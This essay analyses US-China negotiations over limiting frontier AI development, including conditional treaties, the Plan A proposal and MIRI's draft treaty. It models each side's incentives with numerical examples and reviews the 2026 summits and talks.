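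Trigger errors in either direction can wipe out the low-valuing state's small gain. That state would refuse to sign if the trigger missed more than about 46% of the cases in which AGI was coming, or if it had more than about a 30% chance of going off when AGI was not coming. In a false alarm, the state would give up its ordinary benefits for nothing. With a trigger that missed a quarter of real cases and had a 10% chance of a false alarm, it would gain only 0.1 points. The high-valuing state would still gain about 6.5, enough to compensate its rival for the trigger's errors.

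One way to avoid missing AGI is to leave a buffer, as the Carnegie Endowment recommends, so that the limits start when a capability seems near. That makes false alarms more likely, and it is mainly the sceptical state that objects to them. If either state alone could declare that the trigger had been met, the one behind might use a doubtful result to stop the leader, but if both had to agree, either could block the limits. A joint panel of experts might do better, but Finke points out that governments may weigh the risks differently from the panel and see its power as a loss of sovereignty.

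Governments may not have long to argue over whether AGI is near. The scenario Gan uses assumes that AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It also assumes that AI gets halfway there on the model's capability scale only after about 15 months, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If these assumptions are roughly right, governments that waited for the halfway point would have about three months to agree that AI had reached it and to shut down the relevant work. Under Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029 and pause in 2035, which leaves more time to prepare.

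Waiting may also make the limits harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the immediate limits it proposes would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI or in ways of developing it could make them less effective. A conditional treaty carries that risk in exchange for the sceptic's signature, and it does not remove the temptation to quit once the trigger is met.

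## What American and Chinese proposals and talks ask and offer

Few of the proposals put to Washington and Beijing make use of a difference in how much the two value AGI. In most, the governments would agree because both fear a catastrophe, or because China fears losing. Several American experts don't want to bargain over AI safety at all.

### Plan A and the value of a tie

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed buyers, trace the chips already in use, and move them to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and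 that a secret programme running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models, but under a shared limit on the models' capabilities. The United States and China would raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, then pause in the mid-2030s, when the models would be about as capable as the most brilliant humans.

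Plan A is a reciprocal deal with an added concession from the United States, which would give up its lead in algorithms and much of its lead in computing power. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay broadly sympathetic to the plan, the US share of the world's computing power would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%.

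Alexander's argument that an enforced tie would suit China, because it is losing, works only if China expects AGI and minds coming second. Suppose it would have a 20% chance of finishing first in an open race and a 50% chance under the deal, and that finishing first rather than second is worth 100 points if AGI proves possible. To a government that puts the chance of AGI at 0.6, the tie is worth

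0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 18 points.

A government that puts the chance of AGI at 0.05 would value the tie at 1.5 points, less than the 4 points of burdens in the running example. One that is fairly sure of AGI but sees a gap of only 10 points between first and second place would value the tie at 1.8 points, which is also too little to justify signing.

Plan A deals with this by placing the negotiation in 2029. The LessWrong critique *AI 2040* quotes a passage in which the United States by then has a significant lead and enough extra computing power to widen it. The plan therefore relies on the two countries' unequal positions in the race, and it works best if they value winning about equally.

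In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that nearly everyone has reason to want the deal, even if they don't fear a loss of control. He says people outside the United States should fear what an American superintelligence would do to their jobs and armies, and most Americans should fear what it would do to their democracy. He thinks the deal is hardest to sell to an American president or a chief executive who might hope to command the superintelligence. These people have the largest *V*, and the United States cannot sign the deal without the president.

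### What attracts Beijing and repels Washington

Friedman argues that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

Unequal valuations make this problem worse. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 points to Washington and 40 to Beijing, after allowing for how likely each thinks AGI is. If Beijing saw no danger in AI, it would need 4 points to make up for its burdens. Washington could provide them by giving up ten percentage points of its chance of finishing first, but it would lose 10 points by doing so. If it gave Beijing money instead, it would lose only 4. Lax and Sebenius advise negotiators to give up whatever they value less than the other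 side does. A state that cares more about AGI than its rival does the opposite when it gives up some of its lead.

Kokotajlo's remarks to 80,000 Hours could serve as a reply to Friedman. He says his team has no strong opinion about the concessions, and that anyone who finds its version too conciliatory can propose a less conciliatory one. This reply works only if other concessions would satisfy Beijing. Friedman thinks conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile as part of a gradual series of narrow, reversible agreements.

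Forethought shares some of Friedman's worry. If the deal collapsed and a race began, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, so Forethought calls for variants that do more to preserve the present balance. But it judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

The plan's enforcement may favour the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's newer data centres, and the other would presumably retaliate. By Forethought's figures, this exchange would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would also lose much of its economy. It might therefore tolerate American cheating unless it was convinced that the cheating could end in catastrophe.

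Somebody also has to decide when to lift the shared ceiling. The LessWrong critique quotes an episode from the plan's scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi, the two bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The critic objects that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. A coauthor of the plan replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone had one. Without one, the two governments would have to negotiate again each time a new capability seemed near, and their valuations of AGI might have changed by then.

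### Treaties that rest on fear

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require coalition authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

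Under these proposals, the United States and China would each accept limits in return for the other's, without payment. Other countries might receive security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could face sanctions if they refused.

A country that mainly wants AI in its factories should give up less under the treaty because it could keep existing applications. However, DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, so a Chinese company could not train another model on that scale, even for purely commercial use. China would probably give up more ordinary benefits as its companies came to need newer models. The draft lists the loss of the United States' technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

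The case for signing rests on the size of the catastrophe. MIRI's researchers think that misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. A government that thinks AGI is unlikely may still sign if it fears the catastrophe enough, so the objection fails for such a government. In the running example, the low-valuing state refuses reciprocal limits because it puts the chance of AGI at 0.05 and the loss from shared catastrophe at 30 points. With the same forecast, it would accept them if it put that loss above 70 points.

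MIRI's draft estimates that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo, who is more hopeful about acting alone, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. The state that cares more would thus begin by restraining only itself, with no payment to anyone. The two views are compatible if China could reach the frontier in six months by copying but would then advance slowly. If China could keep up the pace without an American leader to follow, the United States would lose its lead and still face the danger.

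In a July 2026 study of how such treaties might end, Finke largely avoids the problem of unequal valuations by assuming that the signatories hold similar beliefs. He says, though, that their incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state, which he puts at about seven months. He recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them.

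His reasoning also suggests what would happen without that assumption. He expects a state that strongly believes in the danger to care less about its sovereignty, and one that strongly believes in the benefits to care more about lifting the limits at the right moment, so he ranks accurate timing above sovereignty for signatories that believe in both. A government that doubted both would probably reverse the order. It would want to be free to leave at any time, while a rival that believed in both would want scientists to decide when the danger had passed. The two could agree on every limit and still disagree about how to end them.

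### Negotiating from a larger lead

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, wants the United States to change China's incentives before negotiating. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he proposes a narrow dialogue on safety and much tighter export controls. He thinks the controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that China would then welcome talks that put "even modest constraints" on American AI.

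McGuire expects China to have little leverage in such talks. This suggests that both countries should accept limits but China's should be heavier, though he does not say so. He also wants to keep export controls off the agenda, so Washington would not offer to loosen them in return.

In the running example, McGuire's strategy amounts to lowering China's *V* and raising its *D*. Suppose the controls cut what the low-valuing state expects from its own programme from 50 points to 20, and raise its expected loss from its rival's programme from 60 to 100. Its gain from reciprocal limits then rises from −2 points to 1.5. If it put the chance of AGI at 0.6 rather than 0.05, the same changes would raise its gain from 20 points to 62.

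But a longer lead makes the United States less interested in a treaty. If its *V* rose from 70 points to 90 and its *D* fell from 60 to 40, it would go from gaining 8 points under reciprocal limits to losing 16. If China believed in AGI, it could make up that loss out of its 62 points, for example by accepting tighter limits than the United States. If China still put the chance at 0.05, it would have only 1.5 points to offer, so there would be no deal. McGuire's plan is much tougher on China than Plan A, but it also depends on China taking AGI seriously.

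Pressure may also fail because it involves demanding too much. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that China was never going to accept the demands implicit in American tariffs and export controls, because self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal since 2020. Biden's controls reinforced Chinese officials' belief that they should not depend on another power for anything critical to national security. Kokotajlo also thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because they led to smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove to Washington that none of them is in a secret project.

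The Biden administration considered working with China instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington could have recruited Beijing to help control the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states, rather than trying to hold China back. McGuire answers that officials thought joint management "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. Mallaby's bargain would have resembled the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with other countries receiving AI on condition that they used it safely. It would not have limited frontier development in the United States or China.

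### Safety work without a bargain

In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject both McGuire's mutual constraints and any exchange of favours. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks. The first topics would be cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

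Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its own policy depend on the other's. They argue that each country already thought the policy wise and that the two had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks because its own security required it, whatever the other did. They would exchange safety techniques that added little to a model's capabilities. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. McGuire mentions a nuclear precedent. The United States developed locks that made its weapons harder for thieves or rogue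 officers to use, and quietly cooperated with the Russians on the technology despite their rivalry.

None of this is any of the four kinds of deal set out earlier, because neither state gives anything up to obtain the other's restraint. It doesn't depend on how much either state values AGI, so the objection doesn't apply. It also adds no restraint beyond what each state would choose for itself, except where it changes what they believe.

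Such changes could still matter. In the unequal version of RAND's race, the high-valuing state accelerates because it gains 20 points from better odds of winning and loses only 12 from the added danger. If evidence from the other side convinced it that the loss was really 25, it would hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same. Sheehan hopes dialogue will also help create that expectation, since officials who know nothing about the other country's precautions will assume the worst. But if the state still put the loss at only 12 points, sharing information would not stop the race.

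Sheehan rejects the kind of exchange that the gains-from-trade argument recommends. If Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for chips, he writes, Washington should walk away, because a half-hearted concession won't make AI safe. This argument is strong when safety means continual research and testing, but weaker when the concession is easier to check, such as not building a particular data centre. Sheehan accepts that working in parallel may not be enough, and thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now.

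### What Beijing suspects and asks for

Chinese officials have so far been more willing to bargain than Sheehan would like. *MAD problem* quotes people familiar with the 2024 talks between the two governments in Geneva, who say the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. The article also describes a suspicion in China that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops. In the same article, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival.

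These suspicions draw on a reading of the Cold War. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A small American lead makes this view more persuasive. If the United States is only seven or eight months ahead, limits could preserve a lead it might otherwise lose. A Chinese official could therefore take an American proposal as a sign that Washington expects China to catch up, and would then have good reason to wait.

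Some Americans are just as suspicious of Beijing. McGuire thinks it treats safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and would be unlikely to keep an agreement that limited its AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also opposes such agreements. Mallaby is more hopeful. On a recent visit to China, he found academics and company heads debating how to align AI with human intentions, and he thought them much more open to discussing governance than Washington assumes.

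Before the talks of September 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions. The first was to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), American policy already mostly meets the second condition. For example, Washington had restricted the release of some American models but had not restricted Chinese open models.

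The same report mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest either side has come to a conditional agreement, although the proposal doesn't specify any capabilities or include a commitment to limit them. Like a conditional agreement, it would suit a government that doubts AGI is near, but it would also suit one that wanted to look cooperative while it caught up.

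The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that Chinese leaders have a selfish reason to want American restraint. They probably believe they can control their own laboratories, and worry more that an American company will rush out a model that nobody can control. The resulting chaos could threaten the Party's rule. If this is right, Beijing might accept limits on its own companies to slow American ones, even if it didn't want AGI itself.

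### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Bessent described its purpose as sharing best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the summit for making the handling of AI more pragmatic.

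The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to also discuss how to "pace the frontier". It proposed an emergency line for AI incidents, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the presidents. Actual limits would come later, if at all. On September 8 Bessent dismissed a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

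The Washington summit later that month produced the incident channel and the dialogue on "super intelligence" that Berkowitz reported. The channel is close to the first item on the think tank's list. It could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, which is useful to both whatever they think of AGI. Neither measure requires a company to slow down or report on its training runs.

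The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, the agreement limits only how their armed forces use AI, so they can still build more capable systems. By early December neither government had announced a limit on frontier development.

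### How much the talks can prove

According to the claim, if the United States cared much more about AGI than China did, it would offer China something in exchange for restraint, and China would ask for little. There is no public sign of such an offer. McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the talks, although chips are what China has most clearly asked for. Beijing also asked for a lot in 2024, when it wanted the controls lifted before it would even begin discussing safety. But a state indifferent to AGI could still want advanced chips for ordinary AI, and any state may open with a high demand.

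If the objection is right, Beijing would show little interest in trading restraint for restraint and would ask for something else. The Chinese position in Geneva fits this well, but it fits equally well with a China that badly wants to catch up and needs chips to do so. Beijing also hasn't clearly turned down reciprocal limits in 2026, because Bessent had ruled out a pause before the September talks began.

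The absence of a treaty after seven months is very weak evidence for the objection. Suppose a good deal exists and both governments know it, but each is holding out for better terms. If they settled at the pace of the slower of Fearon's examples, which takes five years on average, they would have only about an 11% chance of settling between the Beijing summit and early December. Someone who began by thinking the claim and the objection equally likely, and who expected no deal if the objection was right, should raise their confidence in the objection from 50% to about 53%.

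A specific offer would reveal much more. Washington could propose a cap on both countries' training runs, first alone and then with a supply of chips for civilian uses. If Beijing refused the first version but accepted the second for a small number of chips, that would show that reciprocal limits alone are not enough, as the objection holds, and that a modest offer of chips could secure them, as the claim holds. If Beijing refused both, it might value frontier development more than its official plans suggest, or it might not trust the United States to keep supplying the chips.
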